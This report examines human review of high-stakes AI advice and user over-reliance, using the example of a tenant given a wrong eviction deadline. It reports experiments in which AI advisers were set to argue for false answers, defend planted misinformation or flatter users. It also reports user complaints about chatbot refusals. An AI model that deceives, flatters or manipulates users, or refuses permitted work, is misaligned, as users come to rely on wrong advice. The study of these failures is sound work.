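# Human Review of High-Stakes AI Advice: Escalation, User Deference and the Evidence on Protection

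## What it means to send AI advice to a human

People now ask AI systems questions they would once have taken to a lawyer or a doctor. An AI recommendation is output about what a particular person should do or where they stand in their own case. It is high-stakes if a mistake can seriously damage someone's rights, health, money, home or livelihood. A common safeguard is escalation, which means sending a particular recommendation to a human reviewer with the authority to change it. The user is the person who receives the advice and bears its consequences. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) observe in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that people often propose human oversight as a safeguard without specifying what it should consist of. Those details matter a good deal, as a simple case can show.

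Suppose a tenant receives an eviction notice and asks an AI system how long there is to reply. The system gives a fluent, unhedged answer of 28 days, but the correct figure is 14. The notice cites a statute without stating the deadline, the tenant has no legal training, and nothing in the answer looks wrong. A tenant who waits until day 28 will miss the deadline by two weeks and may lose the home without a hearing.

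### Ways to involve a person

The company that runs the system could have a housing lawyer read every answer before it is sent. The tenant would then see "28 days" only if the lawyer missed the mistake too. But everyone would wait longer for an answer, and the lawyer would spend most of the day reading answers that were fine.

Escalation is narrower, because only the answers that some rule or signal flags go to the lawyer. This saves the lawyer a great deal of time, but a wrong answer can reach the tenant unchecked if nothing flags it.

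With appeal or later correction, the answer stands until somebody complains or an audit finds the mistake. That may be good enough for a disputed refund, but it is close to useless for the tenant, who believes the 28-day figure and so has no reason to complain before day 14. A bare referral ("see a lawyer") does even less, because nobody checks the figure and the tenant has to find a lawyer before a deadline they believe is twice as far away as it is.

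Researchers similarly sort human involvement mostly by its timing. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's own privacy watchdog, distinguishes oversight before deployment, in real time and after the decision. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) treats real-time oversight as the most consequential, since an operator can still step in before the output takes effect. Gaube and colleagues separate real-time oversight of single outputs from "systemic" oversight, in which developers watch the system's behaviour over many cases and retrain or redesign it. A developer who notices that the system often gets notice periods wrong, and fixes it, helps later tenants but not the one who has already been given the wrong date.

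The definition of escalation includes the authority to change the answer because, according to Gaube and colleagues, an overseer needs both the understanding to see that something is wrong and the control to do something about it. The British school exams of 2020 are an example of oversight without control. The regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but according to the EDPS, the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. A housing lawyer who may comment on the 28-day answer but not replace it is in much the same position.

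### Trust, reliance and deference

Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is behaviour. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, uses Lee and See's 2004 definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The tenant relies on the answer by planning around it, whatever they feel about the system. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) points out that a person may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it. Many tenants who cannot afford a lawyer are in this position.

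Deference is narrower than reliance. It means adopting a recommendation because of its source or how it is presented, without weighing it against other available evidence. A tenant who checks the AI's answer against the statute and finds that they match relies on the answer without deferring to it. Over-reliance means accepting incorrect output, and under-reliance means rejecting correct output. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated output and neglect evidence against it, is one of the main explanations for over-reliance.

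These definitions can apply to the lawyer as well as the tenant. The lawyer is also short of time and receives a confident answer from a system that is usually right. Some notices do carry a 28-day period, so the figure looks familiar, and the lawyer may approve it without checking the statute. The EDPS argues that when a human accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it, the decision is in effect automated. For the tenant, this may be worse than no review, since the wrong date now comes with a lawyer's approval.

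### Where the idea of automation bias comes from

The research began in aviation. In the 1990s Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and her collaborators Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied the errors people make when a computer takes over part of their monitoring. They published their best-known experiment in 1999 as *Does automation bias decision-making?* *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes in detail an experiment whose design and figures match it.

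Eighty students each flew eight short trials on a basic flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. When a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point, they had to press the right button. There were 100 such events. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The researchers told these students that the aid was not completely reliable and that the gauges and map were always accurate. The aid gave no prompt for six events, and for six others it gave a directive that the gauges or map contradicted.

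Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unprompted events, or about 41%, compared with 0.18, or 3%, for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, about 65%. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one student followed none.

The result is striking because these students underestimated the aid, estimating that about 82% of its directives were correct when 94% were. They would have seemed sceptical to anyone who measured only their trust. This fits Raees and Papangelis's conclusion that measures of trust are a poor guide to whether people rely on a system appropriately.

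Skitka offered several explanations, which Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) set out for pilots. People take mental shortcuts, and they tend to treat a computer as an authority. They also put in less effort and feel less responsible when they share a task, even with a computer. The experiment gives some support to the explanation about responsibility, since students who said that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. However, they answered the questionnaire after the task, so the correlation cannot show whether the feeling or the errors came first.

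The professionals in this research did no better than the students in a simulator, which matters because reviewers are usually professionals. Pilots flying a simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco received a false engine-fire message. The researchers had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators of fire were available. Aviation Today reported that virtually all of them shut down an engine, although they wrote afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

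In a follow-up experiment, Skitka tested whether adding a second person helps by having 144 students fly the simulator alone or in pairs, with both members of a pair responsible for monitoring. The second crew member made no detectable difference to the number of missed events or wrong directives followed. Showing the word "Verify" next to each directive, or telling participants that they must verify, also made no detectable difference. Students given explicit training about automation bias followed fewer wrong directives, on average 2.59 out of six against 3.84 with the usual instructions, but they did not miss fewer events.

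This is evidence that having a second person check is not automatically a safeguard, but it does not show that review cannot work. The co-pilots had multiplication problems to solve, they looked at the same screen as the pilot, and only the pilot could press the buttons. A lawyer who has the notice in front of them and can change the answer is much better placed.

There are other reasons to be careful about applying the cockpit figures to advice. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that complacency about automation arises when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes for their attention. The students were in that position because they had a joystick task that never stopped, whereas the tenant has one question and could spend a whole evening on it. On the other hand, the students had accurate gauges in plain view, and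 the tenant would have to find and understand a statute. Earlier reviews that Romeo and Conti summarise suggest that this second difference matters, because undue trust grows as checking gets harder. So the 65% figure is not an estimate of how many tenants would follow a wrong deadline.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude in the second *International AI Safety Report* that automation bias persists with newer AI tools. They cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants did annotation work with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if doing so took extra effort or if they had a more favourable attitude to AI.

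Skitka and colleagues used "omission" for a human operator's failure to respond to an event because the aid gave no prompt, and "commission" for the operator's following a wrong directive. From here on, this report uses the two words for errors in the AI output. An error of commission is a false statement or wrong step, such as "28 days". An error of omission is a needed fact, rule or warning that is missing. For example, the answer could give the correct 14 days but leave out that the reply must go to the court and not to the landlord, and the tenant could still lose the home.

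### Why following advice is not in itself a fault

The simulator experiment suggests that people can do better with automated advice than without it, so it isn't a reason to follow such advice less. Over all 100 events, students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 on average, and students without it to 83.68. A student who always obeyed the aid would have scored 88. Likewise, a tenant who knows nothing about housing law will do better by following a system that is usually right about deadlines than by guessing.

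The better test is whether people follow the AI's output when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to measure this. It defines a person's reliance level as the probability that they choose the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own. It then compares the person's actual score, B, with two benchmarks. R is the best expected score anyone could reach by choosing between the two recommendations with the information available. R<sup>m</sup> is the best expected score for someone who follows the AI as often as this person does but always picks the most promising cases in which to do so. The gap between R and R<sup>m</sup> is the loss from relying on the AI too much or too little overall. The gap between R<sup>m</sup> and B, called discrimination loss, is the loss from following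 the AI in the wrong cases.

Suppose that 100 tenants each have a guess about a deadline that differs from the AI's answer, and that the AI is right in 80 cases and the tenant in the other 20. If all of them follow the AI, 80 end up with the right deadline. Now suppose that a random 80 follow the AI and the other 20 keep their own guess. On average, 64 will follow a right answer and 4 will reject a wrong one, so only 68 end up with the right deadline. The tenants' rate of reliance matches the AI's accuracy, but they would have done better to follow it every time. If they could tell the right answers from the wrong ones, all 100 would have the right deadline.

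Guo and colleagues found this pattern in data from an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues. Participants answered multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. They followed the AI somewhat more often than was ideal, and Bansal and colleagues had suspected over-reliance. The reanalysis found that this excess reduced their performance very little, and that most of the loss came from accepting the AI's answer on the wrong questions. The exact size of the loss is uncertain because the main estimate uses a benchmark that is generous to the ideal decision-maker, but a more conservative estimate led to the same conclusion.

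If this holds for advice more generally, telling the tenant to trust AI less will do little good. A tenant who can't check the advice would reject right answers along with wrong ones. A reviewer can add the missing information, in this case knowledge of the statute.

The test applies to reviewers as well. The EDPS treats a risk-assessment tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 as a classic case of automation bias because officers frequently followed its recommendation. Frequent agreement is weak evidence of automation bias, since officers who weighed every case carefully would also frequently agree with a tool that was usually right. Better evidence would be how often they overruled the tool when it was wrong.

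### What must happen for the tenant to be protected

Escalation protects the tenant only if four things happen: the wrong answer is selected for review, the reviewer notices the error, the correction arrives in time, and the tenant acts on it. A failure at any step leaves the tenant with the wrong date, so protection can be no more likely than the least likely step.

Choosing which answers to send to a human is hard. The EDPS warns against assuming that automated systems will hand over unusual cases, since many have no mechanism for doing so even when their uncertainty is high. The tenant's case is even harder to catch, because a rule that escalates uncertain answers would miss a confident answer to a question that looks routine.

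The lawyer who receives the answer has to notice that 28 is wrong. That requires knowing the relevant law and probably also looking at the notice itself. A lawyer who sees only the question and the answer may have nothing to check the answer against.

Review also takes time. If the tenant must reply by day 14, asks on day 5 and waits a week for the review, two days are left to prepare and send the reply. Even a flawless correction is of little use if it arrives after day 14.

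Finally, the tenant has to act. By then they may have read "28 days", felt relieved and put the notice in a drawer. They have to see a later message with a different figure, believe it over the first answer and send the reply. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and by that standard a correct answer does not count as protection if the tenant never opens the email.

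## How users respond to confident AI advice

If the tenant doubts the "28 days" answer and looks up the statute, they may catch the mistake without a reviewer. Experiments with lay users suggest that many people would not do this, partly because they get no sign in time that the answer is wrong.

Many people could already make this mistake. In a 2026 survey by Clio, a company that sells software to law firms, nearly one in four US adults had used AI to answer a legal question, and 46% said they would ask AI before contacting a lawyer. *Sending your lawyer AI research could increase your legal bill* (Davies, 2026) quotes these figures and describes clients who send 20 pages of AI research when they have one question. *More lawyers tackle client AI use before beginning work* (Robert, 2026) reports that more clients now seek guidance from AI before they start work with a lawyer. In Britain,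 four in ten adults would consider asking AI instead of a solicitor, according to *Many consumers willing to ask AI instead of a solicitor* (Rose, 2026).

Hilborne (2026), in *People with legal problems turn to chatbots for emotional support*, reports that people also use chatbots to check their lawyers' work. A tenant might therefore take a lawyer's correction back to the system that gave the wrong date.

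The survey figures need careful reading because someone who asks a chatbot what a word in a letter means counts as using AI for a legal question, just like someone who relies on it for a deadline. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier survey in which 45% of participants said they were likely to ask a language model for legal advice in future. Willingness varied by subject, from 25% for civil disputes to 58% for tenancy law.

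### Willingness to act on legal advice

Schneiders and colleagues then ran three experiments with 288 UK residents to test whether people would act on such advice. They prepared 18 questions on traffic, planning and property law, modelled on real posts to a British legal advice forum. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered each question, and so did a lawyer with expertise in the relevant field. In the first experiment, 100 participants each read nine AI answers and nine lawyers' answers. They rated from 1 to 9 how far they agreed that they would feel confident acting on each answer. Half saw whether the AI or a lawyer had written each answer, while the other half knew only that the set contained both.

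Participants who did not know the source rated their willingness to follow the AI's advice at 7.23 on average, and the lawyers' advice at 6.74. A second experiment repeated this condition with 78 new people, and the averages were 7.08 for the AI and 6.82 for the lawyers. Participants who knew the source gave the AI 7.42 and the lawyers 7.30, a difference that was not statistically significant. Naming the source removed most of the difference between the ratings, but there was no sign that the AI label made people less willing to follow the AI's advice.

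In the third experiment, 110 people judged whether a lawyer or an AI had written each answer. Given one answer of each kind, they would correctly identify the lawyer's about 59% of the time, slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

The preference for AI was small, at half a point and a quarter of a point on a nine-point scale, and both kinds of answer scored around 7. Participants also had nothing at stake, so their stated willingness to act on the advice may overstate what they would actually do. The writing may explain some of the difference too. The AI answers were shorter than the lawyers' (124 words on average against 170) and used more complex language, which readers may have mistaken for quality. Three of the AI answers opened with phrases such as "As a lawyer", which the researchers removed only for the third experiment.

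A more serious limit for the tenant's purposes is that Schneiders and colleagues did not assess whether the answers were correct, so their results cannot show whether people would follow bad advice as readily as good. The AI and lawyer answers sometimes conflicted. One homeowner asked about a council that had refused permission for a metal fence and insisted on plain timber. GPT-4o suggested complying. The lawyer explained that the rules for building a fence without permission limit its height, not its colour or material, unless the property is listed or in a protected area. A homeowner who followed the AI's advice might give up a fence they were entitled to build, and nothing in the answer would alert them to that.

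### When the adviser is wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, controlled whether the advice was correct. Participants in their four experiments answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first three experiments the adviser was GPT-4.5, which they instructed to argue for a particular answer whether or not it was true. Over the first four conversations the adviser was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the group. In the fifth it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how many people switched to its answer. They told some groups the correct answer after every conversation and never told the others.

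In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the participant felt unsure about, and the adviser was right about it half the time. In the third, it was the question the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so anyone who switched gave up a right answer for a wrong one.

Share of participants who switched to the AI adviser's answer in the fifth conversation:

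| Participant's own answer | Feedback after each conversation | Adviser always right so far | Right half the time | Always wrong so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure (experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure (experiment 2) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Confident and correct (experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Confident and correct (experiment 3) | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

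With feedback, people learned which adviser to follow, and in the third experiment reliance was 67% for the accurate adviser and 21% for the inaccurate one. Without feedback, they did not learn this. The adviser that had been wrong every time still persuaded 48% of participants to abandon a correct answer, compared with 38% for the adviser that had been right every time. Four wrong answers in a row therefore had no detectable effect in discouraging participants from following an adviser. The difference between 48% and 38% could be due to chance, so it does not show that people prefer a bad adviser.

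The protection from feedback was far from complete. Unsure participants who had just watched the adviser fail four times still switched in 61% of cases, although they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. The students in Skitka's flight simulator similarly followed an aid that they underrated.

The table also shows that when the adviser had a perfect record, participants who had seen that record confirmed gave up their correct answer more often (67%) than participants who had not (38%). Trusting a system that is usually right is reasonable, but it leaves people more exposed when the system is wrong. A tenant who has had a year of good answers about recipes and spreadsheets may be similarly exposed on legal questions, if that trust carries over.

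Prior knowledge gave people some protection against false AI arguments. Pooling the experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that true and false arguments were about equally persuasive to someone 50% confident in their own answer. At 90% confidence, true arguments had an advantage of about 17 percentage points. This advantage appeared only in conversation. When the third experiment used a one-line hint instead, people switched answers much less often (17% against 42%), but they were no better at resisting false hints than true ones. An explanation seems to give people something to test if they know enough to test it. The tenant has no prior belief about the deadline, so they have little to test "28 days" against.

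The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, and everyone received feedback. Participants ended up with the adviser's answer in 83% of conversations with GPT-5 and 65% of those with a human. This is evidence that people rely on AI more than on another person, but the human advisers were fellow participants with no special knowledge, who often had to defend an answer they had not chosen. People might accept a housing lawyer's answer much more often.

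These percentages are not estimates of how many tenants would accept a wrong deadline. Most of the participants were undergraduates, they earned nothing extra for correct answers, and the questions were puzzles. The AI was also trying to persuade them, whereas a chatbot that misstates a deadline usually does so by accident. On the other hand, the AI had to talk participants out of an answer they had already committed to, while a tenant starts without one.

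### Why legal advice resembles the condition without feedback

Jones and colleagues give several reasons why feedback like theirs is rare outside the laboratory. People mostly ask AI about things they do not know, so it is hard for them to notice errors. The outcome may come late, depend on much besides the advice, or never show whether the advice was right.

All of this applies to the tenant. The first clear sign that 28 days was wrong may be a court order. By then the deadline has passed, and the order is itself the harm. Even then, the tenant might blame the judge or the landlord's lawyer rather than the advice. Most people face eviction at most once, so they get no chance to apply what they learn.

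Missing information is even harder to discover. Davies describes a business owner who asks a chatbot whether a late shipment lets her cancel a contract. The chatbot might find the right paragraph, but a lawyer would also ask what she told the supplier when she learned of the delay. She may not know that her email to the supplier matters, and if the dispute goes badly, she may never connect the result with the chatbot's failure to ask about it.

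A good outcome sometimes misleads users about the quality of AI advice. For *Credible, Not Always Correct*, Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) collected 153 first-person accounts of using AI in a real legal matter, posted on six Reddit forums between January 2023 and January 2026. About 77% involved drafting, often letters to an opponent. One user reported that a landlord waived a fee within minutes of receiving a formal letter that cited the law. Several users thought the lawyerly style had made a landlord or employer take them seriously for the first time.

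When a landlord gives way after receiving an AI-written letter, the user learns that the letter worked but not whether its legal claims were right, since the landlord may have given way to avoid an argument. The user could reasonably trust the AI's next answer more, even if it is about a court deadline, where a confident tone has no effect on the clerk.

Among the accounts with a clear outcome, favourable ones outnumbered adverse ones by about 20 to 1. People with a success to report are probably more likely to post, so this ratio is weak evidence of how well AI-assisted cases go. It may be a better guide to what a person considering AI for a legal problem will read. Users reported a favourable outcome in 50% of disputes with an unrepresented individual, but in 25.8% of disputes with an individual who had a lawyer. This is consistent with the idea that a formal letter achieves less against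 someone who can assess it.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Earlier research on machine advice seemed to conflict. In 2015 Dietvorst and colleagues described "algorithm aversion", in which people trust a computer less than its accuracy warrants, particularly after seeing it make a mistake. In 2019 Logg and colleagues described "algorithm appreciation". Their participants gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person, whether they were estimating numbers, forecasting events or judging romantic attraction.

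Both effects appear in the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues. When an adviser disagreed with a participant in the first conversation, participants adopted the AI's advice 83% of the time and the human's 50%, which looks like appreciation. Reliance on the AI advisers that were right only half the time fell only as feedback showed their errors, from 74% in the first conversation to 55% in the last, while reliance on human advisers barely changed. That looks like aversion, or at least like people holding errors against a machine more than against a person.

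Users' responses also seem to depend on the subject and on how researchers put the question. Schneiders and colleagues summarise studies in medicine that found a bias against AI. In one, people judged medical advice less reliable and less empathetic if they believed AI was involved, even under a doctor's supervision. In another, with 1,183 participants, people preferred a human doctor to a doctor assisted by AI, and either to AI alone. Other researchers found a general dislike of machines making moral decisions. Schneiders and colleagues found no such bias against legal advice labelled as AI.

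These findings may be compatible if people express aversion to AI when they compare it with a professional, but rely on it when it is what they have available. A tenant might prefer a solicitor but still follow a chatbot's advice late at night, when no solicitor is available. Seeing AI make errors can also cause aversion, but this is unlikely to help a tenant who has not seen any.

### Whether users check

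Users can make up for missing feedback by checking the advice themselves. In the Reddit accounts, 17.3% of users reported verifying the AI's output independently, for example against an official source, with a professional or with another model. Some compared several models, and one described making the models argue with each other. In 19.6% of the discussion threads, users asked the forum to comment on AI advice while the replies could still affect what they did. Most accounts mentioned neither independent verification nor asking the forum.

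Owens and colleagues point out that these are lower bounds, because people may check something without writing about it. But the accounts come from people willing to discuss their case in public, who may not be typical. The forums were an uneven safeguard. Posts in the technology forums drew an average of 38.4 replies, compared with 2.5 in the legal forums, but only 11% of replies in the technology forums discussed the legal substance, compared with about two-thirds in the legal forums.

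*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) directly observed whether people checked a chatbot's answers. The study gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot whose displayed answer was wrong on three of them. Participants could use a web search button beneath the chatbot or any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened an ordinary web page for every question and 63 opened none.

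Whether the chatbot's answer was right had no detectable effect on whether people checked it. Checking depended mainly on the person, and people who trusted chatbots more checked less. People were also more likely to look elsewhere if they thought a question was hard for a chatbot, but the tenant has no particular reason to think a question about a deadline is hard for one. Trust improved accuracy when the chatbot was right and reduced it when the chatbot was wrong, as one would expect if trust did little to help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants who felt familiar with a topic did worse when the chatbot was wrong, perhaps because a plausible error sounded like something they already knew.

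Opening more web pages did not predict better accuracy, while consulting more AI sources did. This is weak evidence for replacing search with a second chatbot, because the researchers chose questions on which web sources conflict and took the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results. A government page that states the reply period would be a much better check. The researchers also excluded people who agreed with the chatbot every time and finished in under five minutes. Some of these participants were no doubt careless, but excluding them may make the figures understate reliance, since some real users are careless too.

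A user can look up a source without checking whether it supports the advice. Davies gives the example of a person charged in Kansas who receives a promising ruling from Tennessee. The person can find the case on a court's website and feel reassured, but a lawyer would still have to establish what the court decided, whether Kansas follows the same rule and how closely the facts match.

Questioning the AI may not help either. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 77 people to use a chatbot to rank survival equipment, summarise an article and plan a trip. The chatbot supplied planted misinformation and defended it when challenged. They logged clicks, scrolling and typing, and measured how much of the misinformation affected the final work. In the trip-planning task, people who relied heavily on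 the chatbot copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those who relied on it less copied less and edited more of what they pasted. In the summary and trip tasks, the less reliant users also tended to read the instructions closely before turning to the chatbot.

A small group in the ranking task hesitated, typed and deleted questions to the chatbot, and then accepted its wrong answer without consulting another source. An ordinary chatbot is not instructed to defend its errors and may correct itself when questioned. However, Liu and colleagues note that language models also retract correct answers when users challenge them, so a retraction is poor evidence that the first answer was wrong.

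### Disclaimers, hedges and referrals

In 2024 ChatGPT carried the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." If such notices could get users to check the answers that need checking, most human review would be unnecessary. Schneiders and colleagues doubt that they are enough, since they help only if users read, understand and act on them.

There is little direct evidence about disclaimers. Participants in *The Transparency Trap* (2026) read paragraphs of high-stakes advice under different disclaimer conditions and gave 378 sets of ratings. Mean trust was 3.94 out of 5, and participants generally found the advice credible in every condition. They rated the disclaimers' influence on them at 3.25 out of 5, but people are not very good at reporting what influenced them, and none of these ratings measures an actual decision.

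Users can still rely heavily on AI advice after being warned that it may be wrong. Jones and colleagues told all participants before the conversations that "the advisor may not always be correct" and that they should think critically. Unsure participants without feedback still switched to the AI's answer about 89% of the time. Because everyone received the warning, the experiments cannot measure its effect.

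A more basic problem is that a warning on every answer can change how often people rely on the AI without improving their choice of when to do so, which is where Guo and colleagues found most of the loss in their reanalysis. Suppose an AI gives 100 tenants a deadline and is right in 90 cases. If a standard disclaimer leads one tenant in five to disregard the answer, and tenants cannot tell which answers are wrong, then on average 18 will disregard a correct deadline, two will disregard a wrong one, and eight will still rely on a wrong one.

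Expressing uncertainty could work better because it can vary from one answer to the next. In 2024, Kim and colleagues tested this with medical questions and let participants consult other sources. First-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" made people agree with the AI less often and answer more accurately. This is the most encouraging result for any of the easy-to-add safeguards, but the hedges only reduced over-reliance. Yazan and colleagues note that participants with the AI were still less accurate overall than those without it.

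Hedging helps only to the extent that the AI hedges on its wrong answers. If the AI in the example hedged on eight of its ten wrong deadlines and nine of its 90 right ones, a tenant who checked only the hedged answers would have few to check and would usually be safe. But Liu and colleagues report that expressed uncertainty is often poorly calibrated, meaning that the stated confidence does not match how often the model is right. The AI gave the tenant the answer of 28 days without hedging, so a tenant using this approach would not have checked it. Other designs also have drawbacks. Explanations can make a wrong answer more convincing, and interfaces that force users to think before accepting an answer take effort to use and can lead them to reject good advice.

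A warm tone may weaken the effect of a warning. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, half of the participants had a chatbot that gave the same facts as the neutral version but used emojis, praised the question and offered further help. When the answer was wrong, the odds that a participant agreed with it were roughly twice as high with the warm version, other things being equal. The effect on accuracy was not significant, so the evidence is only suggestive. Jones and colleagues also found that AI advisers that flattered participants early in a conversation were more likely to persuade them, but the study did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have been the cause. People facing eviction often want reassurance, and 11.8% of the Reddit accounts described AI as a source of emotional support.

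The remaining simple safeguard is to tell the user to consult a solicitor. Some of the AI answers in the study by Schneiders and colleagues already did this. The paper includes three answers in full, and each ends by suggesting a solicitor, another legal professional or a housing charity. Participants still gave the AI's advice average ratings above 7. The study did not compare answers with and without a referral, so the referral's effect is unknown. The ratings are also ambiguous, because a participant who felt confident acting on the advice may have been thinking of the suggestion to call a solicitor.

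Many users in the Reddit accounts found the AI's caution an obstacle. Refusals and safety filters came up in 19.6% of the posts, and invented or incorrect law in 13.1%. One user facing eviction said ChatGPT wrongly counted caregiver grants as income and then, in every later session, urged the user to contact a law firm that takes cases for free. The referral may have been good advice, but it did not correct the mistake about the grants.

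A referral also helps only if the user has someone to go to. Owens and colleagues cite an estimate by the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, that low-income Americans get too little help or none with 92% of their civil legal problems. Some people ask a chatbot because they cannot get a lawyer, and telling them to see one gives them no further help.

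## Deciding which recommendations a person must review

Warnings and referrals leave most of the risk with the tenant. A stricter safeguard would require a qualified person to check certain answers before the tenant receives them. The argument for this safeguard rests on five claims: AI legal advice is sometimes wrong, mistakes can be harmful and hard to reverse, tenants cannot detect these mistakes, a qualified person can, and someone should be answerable for the advice. Some of these claims are true of only some eviction questions, so they make a better case for reviewing some recommendations than for reviewing all of them.

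### The case for mandatory review

The best-known error rates for legal AI are out of date, because they were first released in 2024 and developers have since replaced the models. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of New York's rules on legal AI, cites research in which general-purpose models answered 58–82% of case-law queries incorrectly. In a separate test by Magesh and colleagues, commercial legal research tools gave wrong or unsupported answers to 17–33% of queries. The tests used questions of the kind lawyers research, which may be harder or easier than a tenant's question about a deadline.

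Good current figures for error rates are hard to find. According to Williams, existing studies measure particular tools at a single point in time, and their methods differ too much to compare their results. The New York State Bar Association has acknowledged that independent benchmarks are not available. Today's models are far more capable, so they probably get common deadlines right much more often than the old figures suggest, but we have no sound basis for quoting the tenant an error rate.

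The argument holds as long as systems make some errors, and better models do not remove every cause of error. If a legislature changes a deadline, a system may keep giving the old one. Models have also tended to accept false premises in questions, so a tenant who writes "I have 28 days, don't I?" may be told yes. Or the tenant may leave out the fact that decides the answer, such as the type of tenancy. Even a 1% error rate would give 1,000 out of 100,000 tenants a wrong answer.

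The harm an error does depends largely on whether the user can undo it. A tenant who sends the landlord a badly worded letter can send a better one the next day, but after missing a court deadline, the same tenant may have to persuade a judge to reopen the case, possibly after losing the home.

The expected loss that review prevents can be roughly estimated as *p* × *c* × *L*, where *p* is the probability that an answer is wrong, *c* is the probability that a reviewer catches the mistake, and *L* is the loss if nobody does. If 2% of answers are wrong, the reviewer catches 80% of the mistakes and an uncaught mistake costs a tenant £20,000, reviewing an answer is worth £320 on average, which would pay for some of a housing lawyer's time. At the same rates, reviewing an answer about a £100 cleaning charge is worth £1.60. The estimate leaves out any harm from the review itself, which may delay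 the answer or make it unaffordable.

The claim that users cannot detect mistakes is well supported when they know little about the subject and get no feedback, as in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. It is much weaker when checking is easy. For example, if the notice stated the deadline, the tenant could check the AI's answer against it.

A reviewer's advantage also depends on the kind of mistake. A housing lawyer can check "28 days" against the statute in a few minutes, but an omission is harder to find because, as Williams points out, the reviewer would have to redo the work. The reviewer's qualification has to fit the question too, since a mergers lawyer may know little more about notice periods than the tenant does.

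The argument about answerability would apply even if AI made no more mistakes than lawyers. A tenant whose lawyer gives them the wrong date can usually complain to a regulator or sue for negligence, but a tenant who gets the date from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, has much less recourse. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) limit the company's total liability to $100 or what the user paid in the previous six months, whichever is greater, although some jurisdictions do not allow such limits. A malpractice claim would also be difficult because it requires some kind of contract to give legal advice, according to Anthony Davis, a legal ethics lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025).

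This is a good reason to make someone liable, but a weaker reason to require review. A company could accept liability for its chatbot's legal advice and insure itself against mistakes, which would give the tenant someone to claim against even if no human had read the answer. A lawyer who approves hundreds of answers a day, meanwhile, may be liable for all of them and protect hardly anyone. Review can stop a mistake before the tenant loses the home, which money may not put right, but it has this advantage only if the reviewer is likely to catch the mistake.

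### What existing rules require

Several rules already call for human involvement, but they place the duty on different people at different times. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect in its current form on 12 November 2026, and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) on 20 November. Both set conditions for the companies' customers. Williams describes two American rules for legal work, Formal Opinion 512 of the American Bar Association (ABA) and Part 161 of New York's court rules. The main EU provisions are Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and Article 14 of the AI Act.

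| Rule | Who has the duty | What they must do | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Anyone who uses its products to make high-risk recommendations | Have a qualified person meaningfully review the recommendation, with authority to change it, and disclose the use of AI | Review comes before delivery to someone who might rely on it, or before a decision takes effect |
| OpenAI's policy | Anyone building or offering AI tools that give others tailored advice requiring a licence | Ensure "appropriate involvement" by a licensed professional | Not specified |
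| ABA Opinion 512 (2024) | Lawyers | Understand the tool's capabilities and limits, and verify its output as the tool and task require | Before relying on the output |
| New York's Part 161 model rule (2026) | Lawyers and parties without lawyers, where the judge has adopted the rule | Carefully review AI-assisted filings and make sure they contain no fabricated material | Before signing and filing |
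| GDPR Article 22 | Organisations making significant decisions about people by solely automated means | Avoid such decisions unless an exception applies, and provide safeguards if one does | Human intervention usually follows the decision, on request |
| EU AI Act Article 14 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively and stay aware of automation bias | During design, for oversight while the system is in use |

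### What the companies require

Anthropic's requirement is the closest of these to escalation, because the reviewer must have the authority to change the recommendation. The reviewer also needs the training or experience to evaluate it, plus a licence if the law requires one for the work, and remains responsible for its accuracy. The requirement covers 11 areas, including medicine, finance and employment. In law, it covers advising individuals on their rights, their obligations or what to do in a specific matter, and preparing documents for them to sign or file. This clearly includes "You have 28 days to reply". It also includes recommendations to the other side of the dispute, so a landlord who uses Claude to decide whether to end a tenancy needs a qualified reviewer and must tell the tenant that AI was involved.

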